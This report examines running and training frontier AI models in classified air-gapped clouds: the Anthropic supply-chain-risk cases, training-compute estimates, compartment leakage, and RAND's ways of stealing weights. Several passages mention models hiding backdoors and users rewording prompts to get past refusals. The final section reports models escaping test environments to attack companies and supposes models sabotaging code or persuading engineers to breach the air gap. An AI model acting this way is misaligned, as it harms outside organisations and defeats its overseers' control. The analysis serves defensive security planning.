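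The department argued on technical grounds that it would be running a "black box" built by a hostile company. In a March 2026 memo, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable the model or change its behaviour during a war, and that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors. The government later dropped the claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. Hidden behaviour from training is a more serious concern, because a malicious developer could build it in before the model enters the air-gapped region, and testing might never find it.

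The two courts disagreed about how much this matters. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that one of the government's two designations of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. She noted the government's concession that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. She also found the alleged danger hard to reconcile with the department's continued efforts to reach a contract.

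In September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rested on a different law. The court found "ample support" for the department's decision, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026). As Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains, the judges thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. They also cited requests that Claude had refused, even though Anthropic had since resolved those problems. The law firm criticizes the ruling for making similar action against other contractors possible.

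The point about training is sound, but it applies equally to OpenAI, Google and xAI. The point about updates is weaker for an air-gapped system, because Anthropic can't send an update without the government's help. The cloud provider and the department test every new Claude model before anyone uses it in operations, and Anthropic neither runs nor supervises those tests.

The government has a stronger practical argument about the risk of depending on a supplier that might withdraw. When the appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation, it weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to Anthropic against having judges manage the supply of vital AI during a war, MeriTalk reported. A developer can't switch off the copy the department already has, but it can refuse to supply newer models, which would soon leave the department with an outdated one because the field changes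 every month.

Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government urged the court on 18 November to refuse, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

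## Whether a frontier model could be trained in a classified region

Agencies can already adapt a finished model inside a classified region. Training a frontier model there from scratch is much harder, and there is no public evidence that any classified region has enough chips to do it. Amazon and Nvidia plan to install 100,000 GPUs for classified work. Used together, they could repeat the largest training run with a public estimate as of September 2025 in about five months or less. A single commercial site in Texas already has three times as many GPUs.

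### Three different jobs

"Training" can mean three jobs of very different sizes. The smallest is fine-tuning, in which an agency further trains a finished model on its own documents or on questions paired with good answers.

A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per token for each weight the model uses on that token. Suppose an agency has a billion tokens of reports, roughly 10,000 books' worth, and a model with a trillion weights that uses only 100 billion of them on any one token. Training the model on those reports would take 6 × 10²⁰ operations. At 400 trillion useful operations a second per chip, 128 chips would finish in a little over three hours.

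Memory is the tighter limit. Adjusting all trillion weights takes about 14 terabytes of chip memory for the weights and working values, which would fill about 100 of Nvidia's H200 accelerators. Low-rank adaptation needs far fewer chips because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones.

Many agencies may never need more than this. Washington Technology's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI* (2026) describes companies that fine-tune open models for classified use rather than compete with OpenAI on training. One person it interviewed argued that a model "85% as capable" (his illustrative figure) that runs on a poor battlefield network is better than GPT-5 in a data centre that soldiers can't reach.

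Reinforcement learning is a larger job. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use it to improve models at coding, mathematics and working as agents. It needs accelerators to produce the attempts and adjust the weights, and ordinary processors to run any code the model writes. Nvidia designed its Vera processor partly for this work. Amazon plans to bring Vera to AWS but hasn't said whether the classified regions will get it.

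Pretraining is the first of the three stages and usually the largest. The model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text, using thousands of chips that work as one machine for months. The table gives rough orders of magnitude for a frontier-sized model.

| Job | Chips | Data | Outside access | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Dozens to hundreds, for hours or days | The agency's documents or worked examples | The finished weights, brought in once | A small cleared team |
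| Reinforcement learning | Thousands or more, plus many ordinary processors | Tasks with a reliable way to score each attempt | Live websites and software for some tasks | Engineers who build tasks and catch models cheating on them |
| Pretraining | Tens or hundreds of thousands, for months | Trillions of tokens of text | A large transfer at the start, then spare parts | A large research and operations team |

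Chips are a serious obstacle to training a frontier model in a classified region. The pretraining text is a minor one, since even a large collection could cross the air gap in under two weeks.

### The chips in place and the chips on order

Microsoft has announced H200s in both its Secret and Top Secret clouds but didn't say how many. A few hundred would be plenty for fine-tuning but far too few to pretrain a frontier model, so the announcement doesn't establish whether one could be trained there. Oracle's promise of parity with its public regions covers services but not the number of chips.

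Google trains and serves most of its Gemini models on TPUs of its own design, but apparently had none in classified use as of early 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Google and Pentagon in talks to run custom AI chips* (2026) relays a report by the technology news site The Information, which cited two people with direct knowledge of the talks. They said Google and the Defense Department were discussing more racks of GPUs in the short term, with separate work on bringing TPUs into classified sites for the first time. One source said relatively little approved infrastructure existed for running classified work at scale.

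Google has since signed its May 2026 agreement, but neither side appears to have confirmed that TPUs are running in a classified installation. Without TPUs, Google would have to run Gemini there on GPUs and could not simply copy its usual training setup.

Amazon announced much more in autumn 2025, when it said it would spend up to $50 billion on AI and supercomputing for the US government and add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity. The money is for data centres with Nvidia chips and Amazon's own Trainium accelerators, and construction was due to begin in 2026. The plan spreads this capacity across Amazon's Top Secret, Secret and GovCloud regions, but Amazon did not say how much each would get. GovCloud is unclassified, so the classified share could be almost all of it or very little.

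The number of chips that classified regions could run depends on how much of the 1.3 gigawatts they get. An H200, with its share of the server and network, draws perhaps 1.4 kilowatts. If classified regions got a tenth of the power and used all of it for computing equipment, they could run about 93,000 H200s. If they got half, they could run about 460,000.

Amazon's August 2026 announcement with Nvidia is more specific about classified computing. The companies plan to build data centres designed for AI, which Nvidia calls "AI factories", for the US government. These will include 100,000 GPUs for work at IL6 and above. The announcement doesn't say where the sites will be, which chip they will use, or whether these GPUs count towards the 1.3 gigawatts. Amazon plans to add 2 million Nvidia GPUs worldwide in 2027 and 2028, but gives no separate date for the government's.

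Outsiders have seen little sign of construction. MeriTalk reported that Amazon gave no locations or detailed schedule when it announced the $50 billion plan. Amazon mentioned the plan again in June 2026 but did not say how much it had built.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates how much computing AI uses, looks for data centres in satellite images, permits and company announcements. It tracks those that will use about 100 megawatts or more, whose cooling equipment is hard to hide. Its dataset lists no US government agency as a user of any site. This is weak evidence that no large classified site was running by late 2026, because several entries list no user, coverage is incomplete, and satellite images can't show which network a building is on.

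The commercial sites are easier to measure. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, first in November at about 1,037 megawatts. SpaceX's Colossus 2, which led in September, is second at about 946, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, is third at about 824. These figures cover computing equipment but not cooling, and Epoch expects about 80 percent of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true values.

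Amazon's government plan spreads its 1.3 gigawatts across regions at three security levels. If it were all in one place, it would exceed the largest single site of 2026.

### How long a training run would take

Epoch's largest published estimate for a training run, as of September 2025, was about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, for xAI's Grok 4. Dividing that by the number of chips and the useful speed of each one gives the training time. The calculation rests on these assumptions:

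- Each H200-class chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. That is about 20 percent of the H100's advertised peak of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* uses as its unit of computing capacity. The H200 has the same peak speed and more memory.
- All the chips work on one training run, on one network, without a break.
- Each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network but not cooling.

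Ten thousand chips would perform 4 × 10¹⁸ useful operations a second and take 125 million seconds, or about four years, to train the model. A hundred thousand chips would take about 145 days and draw roughly 140 megawatts. With cooling, the total would be about 168 megawatts, using the ratio Epoch usually assumes for large cloud companies.

The same method gives times for smaller and larger runs.

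| Training run | Operations | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 104 days | 10 days |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 434 days | 43 days |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 4 years | 145 days |
| Hypothetical run five times larger | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 20 years | 2 years |

AWS put Claude 3.5 Sonnet in its Top Secret cloud in January 2025. The top row suggests that a region with 10,000 H200s could train a similar model in under four months, assuming the region's engineers already knew how.

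The inputs are uncertain, though. Epoch AI inferred the figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet from its benchmark scores and labels its figure for Claude Opus 4 "speculative". No published estimate exists for the closed frontier models of 2026. The last row therefore extrapolates from Epoch's finding that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued for a year after Grok 4, even 100,000 H200s would take two years to match the leading training run, and the resulting model would be badly out of date by then.

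Newer chips would shorten all these times. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records the Abilene site adding 100,800 of Nvidia's B300 chips, which raised its power by 206 megawatts and its capacity by the equivalent of 255,000 H100s. Each B300 has the capacity of about 2.5 H100s and uses about two kilowatts. If software used the same fraction of their peak speed, 100,000 B300s could complete the Grok 4 run in about 57 days. Nvidia's later Rubin chips would be faster still, so training time depends as much on which generation Amazon chooses for the government's 100,000 GPUs as on the number of GPUs.

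Training time also depends on how Amazon divides the GPUs between networks. "IL6 and above" could mean some GPUs on a Secret network and others on a Top Secret one. Chips in a large training run constantly exchange updates in both directions, and a cross-domain solution couldn't carry that traffic. If Amazon split the GPUs evenly, a training run could use only one half, and those 50,000 H200s would need about 290 days for the Grok 4 run.

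A classified site with 100,000 H100s would match the largest AI data centre of September 2024. Epoch AI calculates that this record has doubled every seven months since. When it launched its data-centre database, Epoch AI projected that the largest training run two years later could use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents if trends held. A classified region could still train a good model with far less computing power, but the model would not be the best of its time.

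### Research before the final run

Before the final training run, a developer tests ideas about data, architecture and training methods in many smaller runs, and drops most of the ideas. Epoch AI counts this research computing separately from the final run, and assumes that firms do it several months before releasing the model.

A region with just enough chips for the final run would therefore have none left for research during it. Commercial developers face the same conflict even though they have more chips. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* discusses a hypothetical training run that would have used about half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months. A researcher it quotes called that "pretty irresponsible", because OpenAI also needs its chips for experiments and for serving customers. Transformer cites one estimate that serving takes 44 percent of OpenAI's computing.

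The developer could run its experiments outside and bring only the final training recipe into the region. That would require fewer classified chips, but the know-how behind the model would stay on a network that is easier to attack. It would also slow the response to problems that appear only at full scale. If the model's error suddenly rises in the third month, the researchers who could explain it may be outside, waiting for someone to review the logs for release. If training stops while they wait, 100,000 idle chips at $2 per chip-hour would cost $4.8 million a day.

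Selling the finished model to the public would also be difficult, because the developer would have to move the weights out of the classified network, and reviewers can't check weights for secrets. Pretraining in a classified region therefore makes the most sense for a model that will stay there, with the government as its only customer.

### Reinforcement learning without the web

The air gap is a bigger problem for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, because some training tasks rely on internet access. A developer can normally train an agent to book travel or research a company by letting it practise on real websites, but in a classified region the agent would have to practise on copies.

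Copies work well for some tasks. A maths problem with a known answer needs no internet connection, and a coding task needs only software libraries and a set of tests. Engineers can build a mock shop or travel site, or save millions of web pages for the model to search. But saved pages don't change, and a mock site has only the faults its builders thought of. A model that practised on them may do worse on the real web, though this hardly matters if it will only work inside the air gap.

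The people who write tasks and grade answers may be harder to replace. Developers can hire outside specialists for this work, but many of them wouldn't have clearances. Those specialists can do unclassified work outside the region and send the results in, but only cleared people could judge whether a model had interpreted a secret satellite image correctly.

It makes sense to do general reinforcement learning outside the classified region and use the region only for tasks that involve secrets. If that smaller stage took a tenth of the computing of the Grok 4 run, 10,000 H200s would need about 145 days. It would probably take longer, because accelerators usually run less efficiently when a model is generating text than when it is training on it. The tenth is an assumption, since developers rarely publish the figure.

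### Broken parts and saved copies

Hardware failures are routine in a large training run. If each chip, with its share of the server and network, had a fault once in five years on average, a site with 100,000 chips would have about 55 faults a day. Some faults need only a restart, but others need a technician to replace a part.

A commercial operator can send a broken part back to the manufacturer for diagnosis. In a classified region, cleared technicians have to do the repair, and a drive that has held classified data generally can't leave until it has been destroyed or securely erased. An accelerator's main memory loses its contents when the power goes off, but other components on the board may keep data. The operator would need a large stock of spares on site, and the manufacturer would learn less about why its parts fail. The shortage of cleared specialists would slow repairs further.

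The operator regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the whole state of the training run, so that training doesn't have to start again after each fault. A checkpoint for a model with a trillion weights takes up about 14 terabytes, because it includes the working values that training needs as well as the weights. This makes it the most complete copy of the model that a thief could take.

Moving a checkpoint to another site would take about 31 hours at 1 gigabit per second, the fastest listed SIPRNet access rate, or about 19 minutes at 100 gigabits per second. Two sites at the same classification level wouldn't need a cross-domain solution, but they would need encryptors approved for the link's speed. A project could also begin on an unclassified network and move its checkpoint to a classified one, though moving it back would raise the same problem as releasing finished weights.

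Running one training job across two distant sites is harder than moving it between them. If the sites had to exchange 2 terabytes of updates after every step, each exchange would take 160 seconds at 100 gigabits per second, which could easily exceed the time spent computing. Developers can reduce this delay by exchanging updates less often or compressing them, at some risk to model quality. Amazon's two Top Secret regions are more than 1,000 miles apart, so they are better suited to surviving a disaster than to training a model together.

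An isolated site that the developer built for its own use would avoid some of these difficulties, such as the citizenship rule.

### Training on classified data

The Defense Department's training plans are closer to small training jobs than to pretraining. After its break with Anthropic in February 2026, the department was preparing to have AI companies train versions of their models on classified information, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*, which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. The companies' models would be copied and trained in a secure data centre approved for classified projects. The department would keep sole ownership of the data, and cleared company staff would see it only in rare cases.

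Engadget expected OpenAI and xAI to supply the models. The department hasn't publicly said how much data it would use or whether training has begun. Sole ownership of the data doesn't determine who owns the resulting weights, which would combine the developer's most valuable property with government secrets.

This differs from what the department promised for unclassified work. The version of ChatGPT it announced for service members in September 2026 does not use their data to train OpenAI's models, Fortune (2026) reported.

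In July 2026, the defence contractor Leidos and CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing, announced a classified cloud service for training, fine-tuning and testing models. CoreWeave's platform will run in data centres accredited as SCIFs, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Leidos, CoreWeave Partner on Secure AI for National Security Missions*. The announcement describes a planned service, so it doesn't add any working chips to the inventory.

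Training on classified data could give analysts better answers, for instance about past operations that public sources don't cover. It could also reveal secrets to people inside the government who lack the right clearance. Engadget reports that Aalok Mehta, who previously led AI policy at Google and OpenAI, is concerned this could happen if the whole department shared one model. He told MIT Technology Review that the danger wasn't the public seeing the information, since only the military would use these models.

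A model could also reveal information to people who have the right clearance level but lack access to a particular compartment. Suppose the department trains a model on reports from many compartments, including one that identifies a foreign official who spies for the United States. An analyst with a Top Secret clearance but no access to that compartment asks the model who might know about the official's government. The model could name the spy even though the analyst never tried to get around any rule.

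An ordinary document search can prevent this by checking the user's permissions for each file before showing it. A model's weights have no such permissions, because training spreads what the model learns from each document across many weights. Developers can train the model to refuse certain questions, but users often find wording that gets past a refusal. A filter on the answers may catch a name or a code word but miss a paraphrase. The model could also combine several harmless facts into a conclusion that officials would classify more highly than any of the facts alone.

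The department could train a separate model for each compartment, which would keep the secrets apart but multiply the work of updating and testing. Low-rank adaptation reduces that work. All users could share one base model, and the extra weights trained on a compartment's documents would load only for people admitted to it. An analyst who works across five compartments would still need some way to combine the five sets of weights.

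It is safer to leave closely held secrets out of training and supply them through retrieval-augmented generation, with the usual permission checks on each file. The model then can't learn patterns that run through thousands of documents, which is much of the reason for training on them.

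## Which threats the isolation stops and which it leaves

The air gap around a classified region stops attackers who can only work over the internet, which includes most criminals. It would also have kept the AI agents that broke into outside organisations in 2026 from reaching their targets. It protects much less against employees, suppliers and intruders in the building, and it does not protect copies of the same model kept elsewhere. Spies have carried malware into isolated networks on USB drives for years, and the best-known leaks of classified documents came from people with valid clearances.

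### RAND's 38 methods

RAND sorts 38 ways of stealing weights into nine categories. The table shows how the air gap alone affects each category, without the guards, clearances and shielding that a classified region also has. The last column is an assessment based on how the regions work. RAND's feasibility scores are based on an average technology company, so they don't carry over to a classified region.

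| Category | Methods | Example | Effect of the air gap alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | Exploiting an unpatched flaw | Removes direct attack from the internet, slows other routes |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Phishing for a password | Slows |
| Undermining access control | 4 | Forging a login | Slows |
| Bypassing the main defences | 3 | Finding a forgotten backup | Removes accidental exposure to the internet, leaves other copies |
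| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Imitating a model from its answers | Removes access by the public, leaves authorized users |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Picking up stray signals | Leaves |
| Physical access | 7 | Posing as a cleaner | Leaves |
| Supply chain | 3 | Tampering with a product before delivery | Leaves the way in, slows the way out |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an engineer | Leaves |

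The air gap eliminates none of the nine categories, but it is more valuable than the table suggests. Attackers commonly get into computer systems through software flaws, whereas RAND thinks that probably only state hacking groups could carry out eight of the 38 methods. Those groups are also the attackers most likely to get past an air gap.

### Attacks over the internet

An attacker breaks into an ordinary cloud server by finding a machine reachable from the internet, sending it data that triggers a software flaw, and using the flaw to run commands. RAND counts almost 30,000 flaws reported over a decade with the highest severity rating. It also cites a Google project that has caught attackers using an average of 30 "zero-days" a year since 2014. Zero-days are flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about and so can't have fixed, so even a well-run public server is exposed to some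 of them.

The air gap stops an attacker with no foothold on the classified side from sending data over a network to a server there. The server may still have a flaw, but the attacker needs another way to deliver the data that triggers it.

The isolation depends on the gap staying closed. Many Secret and Top Secret networks automatically test whether anything inside can reach the internet. A single unnamed expert told RAND that these networks had about 300 unintended communications a year, but it isn't clear how many networks that figure covers. An accidental connection helps an attacker only if the attacker notices it in time or already has malware inside that can use it. Still, operators evidently can't assume that a gap will stay closed.

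The isolation also doesn't stop attacks from anyone already on the government network. LeftoverLocals, a flaw disclosed in January 2024, let one program read data that another had left in a graphics chip's memory, possibly including a model's weights. The IL6 rules let two federal agencies share a server, so a similar flaw could expose one agency's model to a hostile program that got in through the other.

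### Stolen and forged logins

For $400 a month, criminals can subscribe to a phishing service that gets past multifactor authentication. An employee who falls for one of its emails may give away a login that works from anywhere. A login to a classified network is useless without a terminal on that network, so most criminals would probably look for an easier target.

Some attackers forge logins. In the Storm-0558 attack, hackers obtained a cryptographic key and used it to create false login tokens for Microsoft's Outlook email service. RAND reports that this gave them access to accounts at dozens of organisations. A classified region with its own identity system shouldn't accept tokens made with a commercial key. That protection fails if the provider has used the same key in both places, or if someone inside steals the region's key.

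RAND is particularly concerned about "break glass" access, which lets a few administrators, lawyers or compliance staff reach sensitive material in an emergency. In some systems, that material includes all the encryption keys. Classified regions presumably have people with similar powers. The air gap doesn't reduce those powers, and it makes these people more attractive targets for a foreign intelligence service because it leaves so few other ways in.

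### How malware has crossed air gaps

In 2008 someone plugged an infected flash drive into a US military laptop at a base in the Middle East. The malware, agent.btz, spread to both unclassified and classified systems, and the Defense Department spent nearly 14 months cleaning it up. *Lynn Outlines Cyber Threats, Defensive Measures* (Daniel, 2010) reports that William Lynn, then the deputy defense secretary, revealed the incident two years later and called it the most significant breach ever of US military computers.

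*Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response* (Nakashima, 2011) reports that the first sign of trouble was a signal from inside a classified network. The malware was "beaconing", or trying to send messages back to its creator. emptywheel's blog post *Operation Buckshot Yankee and WikiLeaks* notes that it had also reached JWICS, the Top Secret network.

It is less clear whether agent.btz stole anything, or whether anyone had aimed it at the Pentagon. Lynn blamed a foreign intelligence agency and called the infection a "digital beachhead" from which data could leave. Brookings' *Insiders doubt 2008 Pentagon hack was foreign spy attack* reports that some of the troops who worked to contain it found the claim of a deliberate attack hard to back up. It also notes that the classified networks had only limited connections to the internet, which restricted what the malware could send. The isolation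 may well have prevented the theft of secrets, even though it failed to stop the infection.

Limits on outgoing data wouldn't stop an attacker who wanted to ruin a model or the chips it runs on. Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's Natanz nuclear facility, didn't need to send anything out. Press accounts attribute it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has acknowledged it. It used at least four zero-days. RAND cites a report that the operation attacked five suppliers and set up several front companies, all to get one mechanic into Natanz with a USB device. Very few attackers could manage this, but those are the attackers SL5 is meant to stop.

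The antivirus company ESET (2021) compared all 17 publicly known malware frameworks built to attack air-gapped networks. A framework here is a set of malicious programs that work together. The 17 span about 15 years, and four became known in the first half of 2020. All 17 spied on their targets, ran on Windows and used USB drives to carry data across the gap.

Most of them let the attacker work from a distance:

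1. The attacker infects an internet-connected computer in the target organisation, for instance with a malicious email attachment.
2. The malware waits for someone to insert a USB drive and copies itself onto it.
3. When that person plugs the drive into an isolated machine, the malware runs there, collects files and hides them on the drive.
4. The drive returns to the first computer, which sends the files to the attacker.

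In rarer cases there was no infected computer on the internet side, and someone on site prepared the drive and collected the stolen files. About half of the frameworks could only carry data out, so the attacker couldn't send them new commands once they were inside the air-gapped network.

Over three-quarters of the attacks studied relied on malicious Windows shortcut files or on autorun, a feature that starts a program when someone inserts a drive. Microsoft patched more than ten critical flaws involving shortcut files in the decade before the study. Updating the isolated machines and switching off autorun would therefore have blocked many of these attacks, though not those that used a flaw before Microsoft fixed it. Alexis Dorais-Joncas, a researcher at ESET, calls air gapping "not a silver bullet" because it does nothing about outdated systems or careless employees.

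These frameworks mostly stole documents, and model weights are much larger. If an infected drive had 10 gigabytes free and left the building once a week, carrying out a one-terabyte model would take almost two years. A copy compressed to a tenth of that size would take ten weeks. A region that accepts data only over a one-way link and lets no drives out would prevent this kind of theft. AI servers mostly run Linux, so Windows malware wouldn't work on them, but it could infect the desktop computers that administrators use to control them.

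ESET's study of 17 malware frameworks shows that attackers can cross an air gap, but not how often they try or how often they fail. Nobody has published a success rate for attacks on air-gapped networks. Isolated machines don't send suspicious files to antivirus companies, so malware can run on them for years before anyone finds it. ESET knows three of the 17 frameworks only from leaked CIA documents. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. Failed attacks rarely make the news either.

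### Insiders

Chelsea Manning, Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira did not have to break into a classified network to leak its contents, because they already worked on one. Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, copied entire databases onto removable media and gave them to WikiLeaks in 2010, even though the Defense Department had banned thumb drives after the agent.btz malware. emptywheel points out that the malware had taken the same route. Snowden, an NSA contractor, took a large collection of the agency's documents in 2013 and gave them to journalists. Teixeira found the intelligence he posted on Discord through his access as a computer technician.

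The air gap leaves this route open, but these cases don't show that weights would be as easy to take. Analysts have to open documents to do their jobs, but they can use a model without access to the file that holds its weights. A single CD also holds over 100 million words of plain text but only a small fraction of a model. The main danger comes from the administrators and engineers who can access the weights.

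Reducing the number of people with access to the weights helps more than almost anything else. Suppose one in every 10,000 such people would steal the weights in a given year if they could. The risk of theft would then be about 2 percent a year with 200 people on the system and about 0.2 percent with 20. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure if more than a few dozen people have access, while others thought such a low limit unnecessary or unworkable. Citizenship and clearance rules reduce the number in a classified region, though they select people for eligibility and not for how much they are needed to work on the model.

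Foreign intelligence services also recruit insiders, and their recruiters can pose as business partners or as campaigners who share the target's beliefs. An engineer who thinks AI is advancing too fast might help someone who claims to want to slow it down. Ana Montes, who opposed US policy in Central America, spied for Cuba inside US intelligence for well over a decade. Robert Hanssen, whom the FBI calls the most damaging spy in its history, said he spied for money.

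Data stolen from a less protected system can help such recruiters. Hackers based in China used a login stolen from a subcontractor to break into the Office of Personnel Management. The breach affected tens of millions of security clearance questionnaires. An intelligence service could use the answers to work out which cleared people might be open to bribery or blackmail, without breaking into a classified network.

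### Suppliers

An air-gapped region has to accept some things from outside to remain useful, so the air gap can't remove the risk from suppliers. In the SolarWinds attack, hackers used one supplier to reach companies including Microsoft, Intel and Cisco, as well as many US government departments, including the Pentagon. In 2024, a common Linux utility was found to contain a backdoor that a project maintainer had unknowingly included. Users had good reason to trust the sources of both products.

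The air gap slows data theft through compromised software. In 2022, for example, attackers slipped a malicious package into a pre-release version of PyTorch, a widely used AI toolkit, and extracted sensitive data from the machines that installed it. The package would have had no way to send that data out of a classified region. RAND thinks core AI software such as PyTorch is unlikely to be secure because it is very flexible and depends on many outside components. A region that runs AI models therefore probably has more of this risk than one that only stores documents.

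Encryption equipment is a special case because the data it encrypts leaves the building. The CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and weakened the encryption of the devices it sold. This gave them access to secrets from dozens of countries over several decades. A similar weakness in the encryptors between two classified sites would let someone tapping the line read everything sent over it, including a model being transferred between regions, without crossing the air gap.

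### Physical entry

An attacker with physical access to a server doesn't need a network connection. Thieves posing as overnight cleaners installed keystroke recorders at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in London, hoping to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. Attackers at a Chicago data facility incapacitated the guard and took the servers, in the fourth break-in there in two years. An attacker can buy a USB cable with a hidden chip that gives them remote control of a computer for as little as $180.

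The air gap does not stop people from physically entering the data centre, so a classified region relies on guards, locks and inspections to keep them out. These should stop ordinary thieves but might not stop an army. During the 2021 coup in Myanmar, the military sent armed soldiers into data centres across the country.

Small installations are easier to steal or capture than a Top Secret data centre. Google's portable appliance fits in a case, and soldiers take it to places where an enemy might capture it. If it held a model, the security of the weights would depend on the encryption and the hardware's resistance to tampering. RAND warns that skilled state teams can defeat even hardware designed to protect secrets, with methods that include drilling, freezing and lasers. Once such a team had the device in its own laboratory, it could also take as long as it needed.

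### Stray signals

An air gap doesn't stop electromagnetic or acoustic leakage, because neither needs a network connection. Spies have used such leakage for decades. The CIA once listened to an Egyptian cipher machine through microphones in an office below the country's embassy. Researchers have since used $3,000 of equipment to extract a computer's decryption keys from outside the room. Others have shown that malware can send data out of an isolated computer through its internal speakers, or by using a disk cable as a radio antenna.

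Many experts consider a full set of weights too big to leak this way. At an assumed 100 bits a second, a one-terabyte model would take over 2,500 years to leak. A 256-bit encryption key would take less than three seconds, which makes keys a more likely target. A thief with the key would still need another way to get the encrypted weights out.

ESET found no case in which any of the 17 frameworks had used such signals, and it advises defenders to deal with USB drives first. That advice is good for most organisations but weaker for a Top Secret region, which should already have strict rules for USB drives. The study also covered only malware, so it would have missed a spy listening from next door. RAND's experts disagreed widely about how practical these attacks are.

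### Copying a model through its answers

An attacker can copy much of what a model can do without access to its weights. In distillation, the attacker asks the model a very large number of questions and trains another model on the answers. In a related attack, extraction, the attacker tries to calculate the weights from the answers. RAND reports that researchers used ordinary access to several OpenAI models to recover one component of each, the table of numbers that represents its tokens. The experts RAND consulted in 2024 gave opinions on extraction that ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible.

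In a classified region the model answers only authorized users, so the air gap stops the public from collecting its answers and slows everyone else. A dishonest user could collect answers but would have to get them out. If reviewers released a million words a day, a billion words would take nearly three years. But the same text is only about six gigabytes and would fit on the smallest USB drive in most shops. Limiting the number of questions per account would make collecting answers slower and easier to notice.

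Few spies would go to this trouble if they could put the same questions to the commercial version of the model over the internet.

### Other copies of the same model

A thief can use any copy of the weights, so isolating one copy does not remove the risk from the others. For example, if a developer's commercial servers have a 10 percent chance of losing a model to theft each year, an isolated copy has a 1 percent chance, and the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − (0.90 × 0.99), or 10.9 percent.

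| Where the weights are | Risk in one year | Risk over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial servers only | 10% | 27.1% |
| Commercial servers and an isolated region | 10.9% | 29.3% |
| Isolated region only | 1% | 3.0% |

Adding an isolated copy makes theft slightly more likely, even though the copy is ten times safer than the original. Only removing the exposed copy lowers the risk. The two risks may not be independent, since one corrupt engineer could have access to both places, but either way the combined risk for one year must be between 10 and 11 percent.

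Each additional isolated copy also increases the total risk. If each copy carried a 1 percent risk a year, ten would carry a combined risk of 9.6 percent, nearly as much as the commercial servers. An agency that wants the same model at both the Secret and Top Secret levels, from two providers and with a backup site for each, would need eight copies.

Organisations often lose track of copies. The US Department of Veterans Affairs once lost records on 17.5 million people when someone stole a laptop on which an employee had a copy. An AI developer may have old checkpoints from training, backups, or a temporary copy that a researcher forgot to delete. If any of these remains on an ordinary server, moving the main copy behind an air gap achieves little. Open models are an extreme case. Their weights are already public, so isolation can protect what an agency types into one but not the model itself.

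Isolation is much more useful for a model that the developer hasn't released. Suppose the developer finishes a model six months before selling it. With the same invented figures, the risk of theft over those months would be about 5 percent on the commercial servers and 0.5 percent in isolation. The risk would rise after the release, but a thief who had to wait until then would gain less of a head start. A model that the developer considered too dangerous to sell could stay at the lower risk indefinitely.

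The same applies to a model that an agency has trained further on classified documents, as long as that version exists only inside the region. A thief could get the original model elsewhere, but not the version trained on the documents.

The isolation does not protect the research behind the model. RAND counts 44 ways a thief could take that research. A competitor with enough chips could then use the stolen ideas to train a similar model without the original weights.

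### When the model is the attacker

An air gap can also stop a model from reaching outside systems. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its software had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About a week later it said that the models had targeted three more companies. On 30 July Anthropic revealed three incidents in which models under test had gained unauthorized access to organisations it didn't name. *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*, an agency report in The Standard, describes the attacks as autonomous.

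All these attacks needed a connection between the test environment and the outside organisation. An air-gapped network would have had no such connection, even if every software restriction had failed. This protection doesn't depend on predicting what a model will try, which is one of the strongest arguments for isolation. However, it would have worked only if the developers had run their tests on such a network, and the classified regions that agencies use would have made no difference to tests run elsewhere.

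A classified region would also be a risky place to run such tests. An agent that escaped its test environment couldn't attack a private company, but it might reach other systems on SIPRNet or JWICS, including intelligence databases and military planning tools. Testing a model for this behaviour would be safer on a separate isolated network that holds nothing else of value. An agency that uses agents for real work doesn't have that option, because the agents are useful only if they can reach its data. The agency has to restrict each agent's access inside the region with the same kind of software controls that failed in the 2026 tests.

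A model doesn't need a network connection to influence the people who use it. It could write a program with a subtle security flaw, which an administrator then installs. It could leave an important fact out of a military briefing, which could lead an officer to make a bad decision. The harm would be the same whether the model did this deliberately or by mistake.

A model might persuade someone to breach the air gap. RAND describes how human attackers can disrupt an important service, hoping that staff will bypass the defences to repair it quickly, for instance by connecting a debugging device to the isolated system. A model that engineers rely on to diagnose faults could recommend connecting such a device. RAND's remedy at SL5 is to keep outside devices disconnected even when a critical service is down, which is hard to accept if the service is supporting a military operation.

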